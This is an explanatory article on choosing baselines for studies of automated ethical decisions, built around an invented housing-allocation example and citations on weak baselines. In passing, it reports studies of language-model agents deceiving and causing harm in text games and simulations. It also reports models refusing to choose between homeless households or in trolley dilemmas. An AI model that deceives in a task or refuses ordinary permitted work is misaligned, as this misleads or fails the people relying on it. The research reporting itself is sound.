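# Choosing baselines for studies of automated ethical decisions: fixed rules and prompted language models

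## What a baseline is in a study of automated ethical decisions

Software now makes or recommends ethical decisions, such as whether a described act was wrong, which of two patients should get a kidney, or which household should move into a vacant flat. Some of this software uses hand-written rules or scoring tools, and some uses large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. To test how well such a system decides, researchers usually run it on a set of cases and count how often its decisions match the answers they have chosen to treat as right. A baseline is another way of deciding that they run on the same cases, so that they can compare its count with the system's.

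Researchers designing such a study have to decide which baselines it needs, and readers of a published one have to judge whether the comparison was fair. Both need a few terms, which are easier to define with an example.

### An invented housing study

In an invented example, a city housing office has 300 cases in which two households want the same housing place. The office has four facts on file about each household: months homeless, number of children, number of health conditions, and days on the waiting list. A panel of people reads every case and votes, and the researchers treat the majority choice as the right answer.

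In one of these invented cases, household A has been homeless for 14 months, has two children and one health condition, and has been on the list for 40 days. Household B has been homeless for five months, has no children and three health conditions, and has been on the list for 120 days. A rule that ranks households by time homeless puts A first, while one that ranks them by time on the list puts B first. Suppose the panel votes for B.

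| Term | Meaning | Example from the invented housing study |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Any procedure that maps a scenario to a decision, whether a rule, a model with a prompt, or a person | A caseworker who reads both files and picks a household |
| Candidate system | The automated ethical decision system whose merit the researchers want to establish | Allocation software that the housing office is thinking of buying |
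| Baseline | A policy that the researchers run for comparison, so that the candidate system's score has a meaning | A coin toss between the two households |
| Fixed rule (heuristic) | A decision procedure that someone writes down in full before the study and that does not learn or change during it | "Give the place to the household that has been homeless longer" |
| Frontier model | A general-purpose language model among the most capable available when the researchers run the study | The strongest model on public sale in the week of the test |
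| System prompt | The standing instructions that a language model receives before the text of the individual case | "Decide which of two households gets one housing place. Answer A or B." |
| Reference label | The answer against which the researchers score a decision, with a stated origin such as a panel, a rule or past practice | Household B, the panel's majority choice in the case above |

"Policy" is deliberately broad and covers people, rules and models, so that researchers can score all of them in the same way. Any policy can serve as a baseline, and a frontier model with a short prompt may be the baseline in one paper and the candidate system in another. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, counted Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as frontier models, but a team that starts later will need a different list.

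*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025), the closest real counterpart to the housing example, asked language models which of two homeless households should get transitional housing, a long-term place with case management, and which should get emergency shelter. The system prompt ran to several paragraphs. It described both services, explained that transitional housing is scarcer, and mentioned that researchers can predict which households will need help again within two years. The same model with a one-line instruction would strictly be a different policy, and might well choose differently.

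### Why a bare score means little

Suppose the candidate system in the invented housing study agrees with the panel in 234 of the 300 cases, or 78%. With two options, a coin flip would agree with any panel about half the time, and would rarely agree in more than 60% of 300 cases. Suppose also that the rule "choose the household that has been homeless longer" agrees with the panel in 231 cases, or 77%. The candidate then does much better than chance, but only three cases better than a rule that any clerk could apply from memory.

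*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) compares several models of about 12.5 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online game in which visitors choose whom a driverless car should spare. A model that gave every character the same weight, human or animal, correctly predicted 57.1% of the decisions held back for testing. A model with a separate weight for each type of character got 73.2% right. Adding two principles, one about whether the car had to swerve and one about pedestrians who cross illegally, raised that to 76.3%. A neural network reached 77.4%. The researchers then looked at where the network did better, added six features describing the type of dilemma to the simple model, and got 77.1%.

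So the network leads by twenty points or by a third of a point, depending on which baseline it is compared with. The researchers fitted the simple models' weights to millions of past choices, so these models are not fixed rules as the table uses the term. A rule written beforehand might well have scored lower.

The scale also needs a reference point near the top. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) used 14 choices between two patients who need the same kidney, each described by age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The majority was contradicted by 17.31% of the human answers, so participants would average about 83% if scored against the majority label. If the invented housing panel were as divided as that, a candidate system at 78% would be about five points behind a typical panel member, a much better result than its 22% error rate suggests.

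### Three kinds of task

What counts as a simple policy depends on the task. In many tests, the system has to judge an act described in a short text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives ETHICS as an early example. This 2020 benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring method) tested whether GPT-3 and other models of the time could predict people's general responses to moral dilemmas. The simplest baseline for such tests is to always give the same answer. If 60 of 100 described acts are labeled "wrong", a policy that always answers "wrong" scores 60% without reading the descriptions.

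Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, object to this format because a final verdict doesn't show whether the system reasoned its way there or matched a pattern. Some researchers therefore look at reasons as well. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) treats agreement on the verdict as one layer of evidence and a comparison of the moral grounds that people and models give as another. Baselines are harder to find for this sort of test because a simple method such as a coin flip produces a verdict without any reasons to compare.

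Allocating a scarce good is a different task, and the invented housing study and the kidney choices are both examples. In a variant, the system receives a share instead of allocating one. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, told each model that it was a pirate with a certain share of the treasure. In some versions they asked whether the share was acceptable, and in others whether the model wanted to swap. The models got the same questions in the same order as 150 human participants.

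Unlike studies of judging acts, studies of allocation can usually take their baseline from real life, because somebody is already allocating the good by a written method. Emergency departments sort patients with a five-level index, and many American communities for years ranked homeless households by a questionnaire score called the VI-SPDAT, as Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can LLMs Rank?*. A method can serve as a baseline even if it is flawed. The VI-SPDAT has fallen out of favour, and its critics point to racial bias and weak predictive validity.

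In the remaining kind of task, the system acts over many steps in a simulated world. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), four copies of the same language model try to survive for 13 turns while the software keeps a running count of transgressions. Fixed rules can also control agents in these worlds. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) uses agents with explicit production and attack rules as a reference for language-model agents in the same simulation, because researchers can trace the rule-based agents' behaviour to their parameters.

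A coin flip scores 50% on a choice between two households, but nobody can say in advance how many people a random agent will deceive in an adventure game, so researchers have to run one to get a baseline. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this on ten text games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which annotates each action for deception, killing and other harms. It set the random agent's violations at 100. On that scale, violations were 96.98 for a language model with an ethical statement in its prompt and 82.3 for an "oracle" agent that used the annotations to avoid violations.

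A score of 96.98 means little without the random agent's and the oracle's scores for comparison. It is a poor result, about a sixth of the way from chance to the oracle. The model also earned 12.39 game points against the random agent's 11.98, so it barely played better than chance. The model was LLaMA 2 7B, a small one from 2023, and its result doesn't show what current models would do. The oracle's score is an average across agents that each avoided one type of violation, and an oracle that avoided all of them at once might score lower.

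Scores from one kind of task are a bad guide to another. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on scenes from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, with the model playing an android, and on a bare text version of a matching dilemma. Three quarters of the models shifted their choices significantly between the two. It is hard to say what caused the shift, because pictures, dialogue and memory all differed between the versions, but a baseline score from the text version cannot stand in for one from the simulation.

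### The reference label is itself contested

In much of machine testing, nobody seriously disputes the correct label, such as whether a photograph shows a cat, but ethical labels are open to dispute. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical a system is, partly because doing so assumes that ethics is objective, which is an open question in moral philosophy. They would rather have researchers talk about values, and state which values and whose. Researchers can follow this advice even if they reject the stronger claim. Even if objective moral facts exist, a study still has to get its labels from some source, such as a panel, and a panel's vote doesn't prove that the panel was right.

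A model's measured agreement with people also depends on the choice of label. Han and colleagues scored the same responses from Phi-4-14B, one of the models they tested, in two ways. Its individual answers matched those of the corresponding human participants 67% of the time, while its most frequent answer to each question matched the most common human answer 82% of the time.

Defensible labels can differ widely in decisions about homelessness services. In an experiment that Pokharel and colleagues later repeated with language models, 458 lay participants chose between pairs of households. Some favoured the household at higher risk of becoming homeless again, while others favoured the one at lower risk, where help seemed more likely to last. A panel drawn mostly from one group would label many of the pairs the opposite way from a panel drawn mostly from the other.

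Pokharel and colleagues also had two official scoring tools and a record of who received intensive help. The language models resembled lay people in the paired choices, but their rankings of real households had almost no correlation with the official scores (between −0.20 and 0.22). These results are hard to compare because privacy rules limited the researchers to small local models for the real households, while they used mostly larger models for the paired choices. For families and young people, neither the official tools nor the models predicted who received help much better than chance, although the supply of suitable housing also affected who received it. Lay judgment, official scores and past practice could each serve as the reference label for the same decision, and a candidate system could perform well against one and poorly against another.

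Even when experts write the scoring guides, a model's score can depend on how the guides are worded. MoReBench is a set of moral dilemmas with scoring guides written by professional philosophers. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the guides broke the benchmark's requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting those guides to meet the requirement raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points, with no change to the models' answers.

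Even when the labels are disputed, a baseline lets researchers make a narrow comparative claim. If the candidate system in the invented housing study scores 78% and the best fixed rule scores 70%, the researchers can say that the candidate agreed with this panel more often than the rule did on these 300 cases, but not that it chose the more deserving household. The claim is weaker if the baseline was a poor one, and circular if the panel, or whoever wrote the labels, was following one of the competing policies. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) draws on a distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. A score against a panel's choices measures performance, for the candidate and the baselines alike, and doesn't reveal motives or reasons.

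## Deciding which baselines a claim requires

Researchers who study automated ethical decisions usually make more than one claim. They may say that their software weighs the facts of each case, improves on current practice, and does better than a general-purpose language model would. Each claim compares the software with something different, so a baseline that supports one can be useless for another. Researchers therefore do best to decide which claims they hope to publish before choosing the baselines to run.

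The table does this for five common claims. An incumbent rule is the rule or scoring tool that an institution already uses for the decision. In the invented housing study, the office's incumbent rule gives each place to the household that has been on the waiting list longer. "Machinery" means whatever the developers added to a language model to improve its decisions, such as extra training, a list of principles or a debate between several copies. All the scores are invented, and the candidate system again agrees with the panel in 234 of the 300 cases.

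| Claim about the candidate system | Baseline that the claim needs | Example from the invented housing study | Invented score out of 300 (candidate: 234) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses the facts at all | A random policy and a constant policy | A coin toss; "always household A" | 150; 156 |
| It decides better than a simple rule | The best plain fixed rule | "Choose the household that has been homeless longer" | 231 |
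| It decides better than present practice | The incumbent rule | "Choose the household that has been on the list longer" | 174 |
| It decides better than a model that anyone could ask | A current frontier model with a set prompt | The strongest model on public sale, with two sentences of instructions | 240 |
| The added machinery helps | The candidate's own underlying model without the machinery | The model inside the software, asked directly | 225 |

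If the researchers had run only the waiting-list rule as a baseline, they could truthfully have reported a lead of 60 cases, or 20 percentage points. The other baselines make the result look much more modest. A one-line rule comes within three cases of the candidate, and the strongest model on the market beats the candidate by six. The machinery may well help, since the candidate agreed with the panel on nine more cases than the model inside it. But the office might do better still with the newer model and no machinery, and gaps this small could also be due to chance.

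### What each baseline rules out

Researchers compare a system with random and constant policies to rule out the possibility that its score doesn't depend on the facts of the cases. In the invented housing study, the two policies score about the same because the panel chose household A in 156 of the 300 cases (52%). If the panel had chosen household A much more often, the researchers could bring the constant policy's score back to about 50% by shuffling which household comes first in each file.

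When one label is much more common than the others, a constant policy that always predicts it can be hard to beat. *Evaluation of Aesthetic Outcomes Following Botulinum Toxin Treatment* tested whether four frontier models could tell from before-and-after images how many regions of a patient's face had improved. Always giving the most common number would have been right 87.0% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 37.4% of the time and Grok 4.1 5.2%. Without this baseline, a reader might have taken 37.4% for modest skill at a difficult task.

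A simple rule can show whether a complicated system is worth its complexity, but only if someone has tuned the rule carefully. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 survey papers on evaluation in machine learning and listed fields in which carefully tuned simple methods had matched complex ones. On tables of clinical data, for instance, logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about each patient, did as well as deep neural networks. A housing file with four numbers per household is similar data.

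A claim about how a system compares with current practice requires the rule now in use as a baseline. If caseworkers decide without a written rule, their recorded decisions can serve as the baseline instead. The comparison is circular if the reference labels come from past practice.

The frontier model baseline represents what a buyer could do without the candidate system, which is to paste the case into a chatbot. The model has to be current when the study runs, and even large companies have used outdated baselines. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) cites the launch of Claude 3, which its developer compared with GPT-4 although the stronger GPT-4 Turbo was already available.

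To show that an added component helps, researchers have to test the system without it. Debate is one such component, and it seems well suited to ethical questions because several models argue about a case and revise their answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that debate sometimes produced worse final answers than one model alone, and that a weak participant could worsen a strong one's answers. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) tested several forms of debate on six pairs of models that had to find errors in other models' output. One competitive form scored 14 to 45 points lower than the stronger single model on four of the six pairs. Another form, called ColMAD, did better than the single model on average. Researchers could tell which form helped only by also running the single model.

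Researchers should also give the bare model the same budget as the full system. If the candidate queries its model nine times per case and the baseline queries it once, some of the gain may come from the extra queries. *PACE* (2026), a paper on multi-model systems, summarizes recent audits of this problem. In one, by Tran and Kiela, a single model matched or beat models debating each other when it could generate as much reasoning text as they did. In another, by Nguyen and colleagues, asking one model repeatedly and taking its most common answer did at least as well as debate in 93% of the matched settings. The audits cover reasoning and tool use, so they are a good reason to run the same check on ethical cases, but the results there may differ.

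Many studies also report human decisions and the score of an oracle that can see the reference labels. These are useful reference points near the top of the scale, but they cannot replace any of the baselines. Even if the candidate in the invented study agrees with the panel as often as a typical panel member does, a one-line rule may do the same. The oracle scores 300 out of 300 in that study by definition, but it is not a system that a housing office could use.

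### A minimum set for most studies

Most authors claim or imply that their system uses the details of each case, beats simple methods and offers something that an ordinary language model doesn't. Testing these claims requires at least a random policy and a constant policy, the best plain rule, and a current frontier model with a fixed prompt. If an institution already makes the decision, the study should also include the institution's current rule. If the system being tested contains a language model, the study should also include that model without the system's other components.

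Researchers sometimes choose baselines that ignore recent progress and sometimes forget simple approaches, which is a reason to run both a one-line rule and the most capable model on the market. *Machine learning for medical imaging* warns against both mistakes. It cites work on brain scans in which convolutional neural networks, then the fashionable method, were no better at diagnosing Alzheimer's disease than older support vector machines.

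A study can sometimes omit a baseline. No institution decides whom a driverless car should spare, so a study of that question has no incumbent rule to run. A plain rule may be impossible if each scenario is a page of prose with no recorded facts to apply it to. If the candidate runs on the strongest available model, that model without the candidate's machinery is also the frontier-model baseline, so one run can serve both claims as long as the prompt is fair. Random and constant policies take almost no effort to run, so there is no good reason to leave them out.

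A study that omits a baseline must also omit the claim that depends on it, from the abstract as well as the results. Work without that claim can still be publishable. In the blog post *Use Proper Baselines!*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter suggests that when a task is new and no earlier method exists, researchers present the task and its data as their contribution, and their own algorithm as a first attempt for others to beat. A team with a new set of ethical cases could do the same.

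### Weak baselines in other fields

The best evidence of what happens when researchers choose weak baselines comes from research on search engines. Many teams in that field test their systems on collections from TREC, a series of shared exercises with fixed documents and queries. Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, gathered the TREC results published at two leading conferences, from 1998 to 2008 at one and from 2004 to 2008 at the other. Dozens of papers reported improvements, often statistically significant ones, but the review found little evidence that the technology had improved. The reported improvements were often over baselines that were worse than the median system in the original exercise.

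The same team reported in a short workshop paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, that the 108 papers had used 83 different test collections, which made it hard to notice the lack of progress. On one collection, a free search system called Terrier beat all but four of the results published since its release in 2005. Results on a separate web search task did improve steadily over the years, so the method could detect progress where there was some.

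Nine years later, Lin argued in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* that the problem had persisted after researchers adopted neural networks. He picked two new papers and ran a carefully tuned older method, which adds related words to the user's query, on the same test. It scored 0.2973 against 0.2971 for the best neural model in one paper, and 0.2991 against 0.272 in the other. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the second paper, because its main experiments used a different collection.

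Two papers are weak evidence about a whole field, as Lin admitted. Yang, Lu and colleagues, including Lin, then took the best score, excluding oracle runs, from each of 109 papers that had used this test (*Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, 2019). In 36 papers (33%), the baseline was worse than the median system of the original 2004 exercise. In 65 (60%), even the best result was worse than the older method with its default settings. The team also added five neural models, one at a time, to the well-tuned older method. Only one of the five brought a significant improvement, and its gain is more believable because the starting point was strong. Lin changed his mind within a year and recanted in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), citing the rapid progress since his first article.

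Some medical studies have used a baseline that looked reasonable but was wrong for the question being asked. *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* (DeMasi, Kording and Recht, 2017) examined studies that used phones and other sensors to predict people's moods. The usual baseline always predicted the whole group's most common state for everyone. But moods differ more from one person to another than from one day to the next, so predicting each person's own usual state works much better. About 77% of the studies ignored this personal baseline.

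DeMasi and colleagues then ran six prediction tasks of their own using phone location data, and the best model did not significantly beat the personal baseline in any of them. For stress among 15 students, guessing each student's usual state was wrong on 29.19% of days, and the model was wrong on 29.09%. Researchers can make the same mistake when they evaluate some ethical systems. If developers say that their software has learned an individual caseworker's values, they should compare it with that caseworker's most frequent answer, not just with the most common answer in the office.

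McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow and compared its speed with that of a standard method. Machine learning was reported to be faster in 76. In 60 of those (79%), the baseline was weak, either because the standard method was slowed by running at a much higher accuracy than machine learning, or because it was an inefficient choice for the problem. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method was faster in seven. In one highly cited paper, the speed-up fell from 1,000 times to 7 times, and in another, a method that had seemed 24 times faster was 10 times slower.

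In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published a similar audit of seven popular language-model papers on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* reports that most of the papers gave the model a much lower score before training than the model's original developers had published. In several cases, the trained model was worse than the untrained one when evaluated correctly. Better prompts, answer formats and sampling settings could have brought the same gains without training. A team that trains a model on ethical cases and sees its agreement with a panel rise from 60% to 78% should therefore check whether a bad prompt caused the 60%.

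Adding components to a model may also help less as models improve. *PACE* cites an evaluation by Kim and colleagues of 260 configurations on six benchmarks. Using several models together helped less as the single model's score rose, and hurt once that score passed about 45%. If something similar holds for ethical decisions, a module that helped a small model from 2023 could make a current one worse.

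### Naming the baselines before seeing the results

Few of these researchers were trying to deceive anyone. Lin suspects that confirmation bias leads researchers to tune their own methods harder than the baselines. *Use Proper Baselines!* describes a doctoral student whose algorithm did slightly better than a published result in one experiment and hugely better than the baseline in all the others. He had built those other baselines himself, and when Reiter asked, he said he had tuned his own algorithm carefully but had not tuned the baselines at all. Leech and colleagues list 44 questionable practices and mark which of them could be accidental. They think a researcher could accidentally put less work into a baseline's settings or prompt, but could not accidentally choose a weak baseline.

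That last judgment may be too harsh, because honest researchers can also end up with a weak baseline if they choose it after seeing the results. Suppose five plain rules would each agree with a panel 75% of the time in the long run, with independent errors. On 300 cases, each score has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so the lowest will be around 72% on average. The researchers see these scores, find reasons to consider one rule more natural than the rest, and report only that one. If it happens to be the lowest, the choice alone adds about three points to their system's margin over the baseline.

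Picking the highest of the five scores has the opposite effect and is unfair to the candidate, because that score averages about 78%. A candidate that still wins has passed a harder test. Researchers can avoid both errors by choosing the rule on separate practice cases, or by naming all five rules in advance and reporting all five scores.

Authors also choose which comparisons to mention. McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 papers that claimed a faster method with 60 papers on a different method that its users knew was slower than standard ones. In the first group, 80% of papers mentioned speed relative to standard methods in the abstract, compared with 8% in the second. Three of the 76 papers used a weaker baseline in the abstract than in the results section or appendix.

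Registration removes much of this freedom. Before they run the test, the researchers put a dated plan in a public registry. The plan lists every baseline, the claim each one tests, and the comparison that will decide the main claim. In the invented housing study, the plan might state that the main comparison is with the time-homeless rule, that the frontier model will be the strongest on public sale on a given date, and that the paper will report every listed policy whatever its score. The team can still add a baseline after seeing the results, as long as the paper says so.

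Leech and colleagues think that evaluations are easier to register than the development of new models, which rarely follows a plan. McGreivy and Hakim also recommend registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the results however they turn out. They also want authors to explain how they chose their baselines and why the comparison is fair. This explanation matters because registration doesn't make a weak baseline stronger or ensure that anyone tunes it properly. Reiter suggests letting someone else build, tune and test the baselines, preferably someone with no stake in the candidate system.

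### Verified systems, cost and closed models

Some builders of ethical machines would object to being compared on accuracy, because they offer something else: they write ethical requirements as formal rules and prove how the rules behave. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, complain that most work in machine ethics comes with an informal evaluation or none, and that very few researchers support their claims with formal proof. In their method, experts write fuzzy rules, in which a statement such as "the risk is high" can be true to a degree. The researchers then turn the rules into a Petri net, a kind of graph that lets them trace systematically which conclusions the rules can reach. They search it for faults: rules that depend on a fact that nothing supplies, rules that draw opposite conclusions from the same facts, loops, and duplicates.

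A test on 300 cases cannot give this assurance. Suppose the law forbade the invented housing office to count a health condition against a household. A proof could show that a system obeys this law for every possible pair of households, while a language model that obeyed it in all 300 cases might break it in the next. Even if the model agreed with the panel two points more often than the verified system, the office would have good reason to prefer the verified system. The objection is therefore sound for claims of this kind, which need a proof but not a model baseline.

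The guarantee covers little beyond missing facts, contradictions, loops and duplicates. The rule "always choose household A" has none of these faults, so passing the checks doesn't make a policy good. To show that a verified system decides well, researchers need reference labels and baselines. Dyoub and Lisi mention an "ethical Turing test", proposed by Anderson and colleagues, which a machine passes if a significant number of its answers match an ethicist's. On choices with two options, a coin toss would match about half of them. A one-line rule is also a necessary baseline for anyone who claims that a large set of rules decides better, because the one-line rule is at least as easy to verify. A frontier model is optional here, but the housing office could use one to measure how much agreement with the panel it gives up in return for the guarantee.

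Cost is a weaker objection in a study of this size. Three hundred case files of 200 words each come to 60,000 words, and the panel's time will usually cost far more than the model's answers. Long simulations are more expensive because the model has to act at every turn and the researchers have to repeat each run. A team that cannot afford to run the frontier model on every scenario could run it on a random sample drawn in advance, or use a cheaper model and limit the claim to that model.

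Closed models are a more serious problem because only their owners can store and run them. Leech and colleagues cite a data set on 63 commercial machine-learning services, more than 60% of which changed substantially in performance over time. A year after publication, nobody may be able to repeat the frontier-model run. Researchers can save every answer the model gave and also run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep. But if the closed model is stronger, the open one cannot replace it, because the claim is about the best model a buyer could have used when the study ran.

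Authors need a frontier-model baseline to claim that their system outperforms language models. They also need one to claim more broadly that it advances automated ethical decision-making, because asking a general-purpose model is now an obvious way to automate such a decision. The same applies if they recommend that an institution adopt their system and the institution could lawfully use a general-purpose model instead. A claim about what the machinery added to a model contributes requires that same model on its own as a baseline, even if it is no longer among the best. Authors can leave language models out if they claim only that their rule-based software agreed with the panel more often than the waiting list did, or that it can never count a health condition against a household.

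## Building the fixed-rule baselines

A fixed rule takes almost no compute to run, but someone has to write it in enough detail that two people applying it independently would make the same decision on each of the 300 case files. Most one-line rules aren't detailed enough at first because they don't specify how to handle ties, units and blank fields.

In another case from the invented housing study, household A has been homeless for 14 months, has no children and two health conditions, and has been on the waiting list for 30 days. Household B has been homeless for five months, has three children and one health condition, and has been on the list for 90 days. The table lists eleven rules for this choice, in rough order of complexity.

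| Rule | Exact procedure | Choice in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Flip a fair coin: heads A, tails B | Either |
| Constant | Choose the household listed first | A |
| Refusal | Give no answer | None |
| Most common label | Count the panel's choices in separate practice cases and always give the more common one | A, if A was more common |
| First come, first served | Choose the household with more days on the list | B |
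| One decisive feature | Choose the household with more months homeless | A |
| Count of features | For each of the four facts, give a point to the household with the higher number; choose the one with more points | Tie, 2 to 2 |
| Equal-weight sum | Divide each number by the largest in the files, add the four results, choose the higher total | B, 2.04 to 1.50 |
| Incumbent rule | Apply the institution's own rule or scoring tool unchanged (here, the waiting list) | B |
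| Greatest total benefit | Choose the household with more people, counting one adult in each | B |
| Prohibition first, then benefit | Never pass over a household homeless for more than 12 months for one homeless for less; if that doesn't settle the case, choose the household with more people | A |

Four of these rules choose A, four choose B, and the other three don't settle the case. A study needs only the rules its claims require, but a team that writes out the whole list is less likely to overlook a strong one.

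### Rules that ignore the facts

With two options, researchers can report the expected score of 150 without flipping coins. A single set of flips could easily score anywhere from 133 to 167, which would make the candidate system look better or worse by luck. In a simulation, where researchers have to run the random policy, they should run it many times and record the seed, the number that starts the random generator, so that others can repeat the runs.

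A refusal rule is a useful baseline when some of the policies in the study refuse to choose. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) gave eight models the standard trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pulls a lever that sends it towards one person. Seven models endorsed pulling the lever. The eighth, from the company Mistral, declined to choose, and it also declined in the prisoner's dilemma. In the study by Pokharel and colleagues, GPT-4 at first refused to choose between homeless households, saying it wasn't qualified, and the team repeated the prompt until it chose.

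In the invented housing study, a refusal never matches the panel, so the refusal rule scores zero. In the trolley problem, it is less clear how to count a refusal. A model that declines to answer leaves the lever alone, but so does someone who believes that pulling it would be wrong. Researchers therefore need separate rules for "gives no answer" and "chooses to do nothing", and separate codes for them in the data.

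The most common label has to come from practice cases, because counting labels in the test cases would use the test answers to build the rule. In their study of pirates and treasure, Han and colleagues used a much stronger version as a reference line, taking the most common human answer to each question. That line is the best possible score for giving one answer per question, but it isn't a fixed rule, because nobody could have written it down before people answered the questions.

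### Rules that use the facts

First come, first served and longest homeless each use a single fact. The file has four facts, so four such rules are possible. Prioritising more months homeless or more health conditions favours A, while prioritising more children or more days on the list favours B.

The count of features uses all four facts but ignores the size of each difference. The equal-weight sum takes size into account. In the invented files, the largest values are 24 months, four children, three health conditions and 120 days, which gives these totals:

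| Fact | Largest value in the files | Household A | Household B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months homeless | 24 | 14/24 = 0.58 | 5/24 = 0.21 |
| Children | 4 | 0/4 = 0.00 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Health conditions | 3 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Days on the list | 120 | 30/120 = 0.25 | 90/120 = 0.75 |
| Total | | 1.50 | 2.04 |

B wins because its leads on children and waiting time are bigger than A's leads on the other two facts. Equal weights involve a moral judgment, even if they sound neutral. Here they treat four children and 24 months without a home as equally strong claims. Somebody also has to decide that a higher number counts in a household's favour, which is debatable for some facts.

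### Ties, scaling and missing data

The count rule can tie often. If each of the four facts were equally likely to favour either household, independently of the others, the count would tie in 6 of the 16 possible patterns, or 37.5% of cases. In the invented study, that would be about 112 of the 300 decisions. If ties go to the household that has waited longer, waiting time decides all of these cases. If they go to the household listed first, the rule becomes a constant policy in these cases.

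Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared language models with a count rule and an equal-weight rule, and gave every tie to option A. They showed each pair of options in both orders, so neither option gained from the tie-break. A team that shows each pair only once can flip a coin or give the rule half a point for each tie. Every rule in the study should handle ties the same way.

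Scaling can reverse a decision. If the researchers add the raw numbers without dividing, and waiting time is in days, A gets 46 and B gets 99, so B wins. In months, A gets 17 and B gets 12, so A wins. Dividing by the largest value solves the units problem but makes the result depend on other households in the files. If one family elsewhere had eight children and one household had waited 600 days, A's total would be 1.30 and B's 1.07. The place would go to A although nothing about either household had changed. The researchers can avoid this by taking the maximum values from the practice cases, writing them into the rule, and capping anything larger.

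Suppose nobody recorded how many children B has. If a blank counts as zero, B's total falls to 1.29 and A wins. If it counts as the average for all households, say one child, B's total is 1.54 and B wins. If the rule ignores the number of children for both households, A wins again. All three treatments are reasonable, so the written rule has to specify one.

### Scoring tools and rules from ethical theories

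When an institution already uses a scoring tool, researchers have to copy it rather than design their own, using the institution's version and its treatment of blanks and ties. The VI-SPDAT questionnaire for homeless households, for example, has 35 questions for single adults, 41 for young people and 54 for families, and a set rubric turns the answers into points. Pokharel and colleagues checked the effect of ties by breaking them at random ten times. The resulting rankings correlated above 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. Ties therefore had little effect on the full ranking, but the tie-break decides any choice between two households with equal points.

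A scoring tool is also not quite the same as present practice, because caseworkers see the scores and can depart from them. If past decisions are on record, a study can report the tool and the decisions as separate baselines.

Rules from ethical theories are harder to write, because the theories don't define key terms precisely. "Greatest total benefit" could mean the most people housed, as in the table, or the largest fall in a household's risk of becoming homeless again. The office's files don't include the number of adults, so the rule in the table has to assume one in each household.

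The wording of a prohibition can also decide a case. In a second version of the trolley problem, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone in front of it. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Meta's model pulled the lever to minimize harm but would not push someone, because that would be active killing. The rule "never actively kill, then save the most people" can't reproduce both choices if pulling the lever also counts as active killing. "Never use a person's death as the means of saving others" forbids pushing someone but permits pulling the lever. Researchers also need a fallback for when every option breaks the prohibition.

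Fairness rules are easier to build because economists have already written many of them as formulas. In one of the questions that Han and colleagues asked, four pirates divide a treasure, and one of them has to judge the split. That pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and their own share at $73. Under the proportionality rule, the pirate accepts any share worth at least a quarter of the whole, which is $59 here, so the pirate accepts. Under the envy-freeness rule, the pirate accepts only if they value no other pirate's share more than their own. Researchers can't apply this rule here because the question doesn't include how the other three pirates split the rest. A rule that depends on missing facts can serve as a baseline only if the researchers give the same facts to every policy.

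### When the scenarios are prose

The rules so far take four numbers as input, but many ethical scenarios are paragraphs of text. Suppose a file reads: "Since her marriage ended in spring she has mostly slept at her sister's, with two weeks in a shelter. Her sons live with her and her daughter comes at weekends." Someone has to decide whether staying with a sister counts as homelessness before applying the longest-homeless rule, and whether there are two children or three before applying the count rule. These decisions are as much a part of the rule as the formula is, although published descriptions can easily leave them out.

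Even structured questionnaires leave researchers to decide which answers to group together. The answers that Pokharel and colleagues analysed include "couch-surfing", "couch-hopping" and "place-to-place" as separate living arrangements. Merging them into one category will produce a different rule from keeping them separate.

Extraction can break information parity, the condition that all compared policies receive the same facts and the same statement of the decision criteria. The rule may have an advantage because a person has already extracted and cleaned the relevant facts, while the language model has to find them in the text. The model may instead have the advantage because the paragraph contains details that panel members noticed but that are missing from the table.

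Extraction errors also make the rule look weaker than it is. Suppose the longest-homeless rule would agree with the invented panel in 77% of cases if every figure were right, but the extraction reverses the order of the two households in one case out of ten, at random. The rule's score falls to about 72%, and a candidate system at 78% would seem to lead by six points instead of one.

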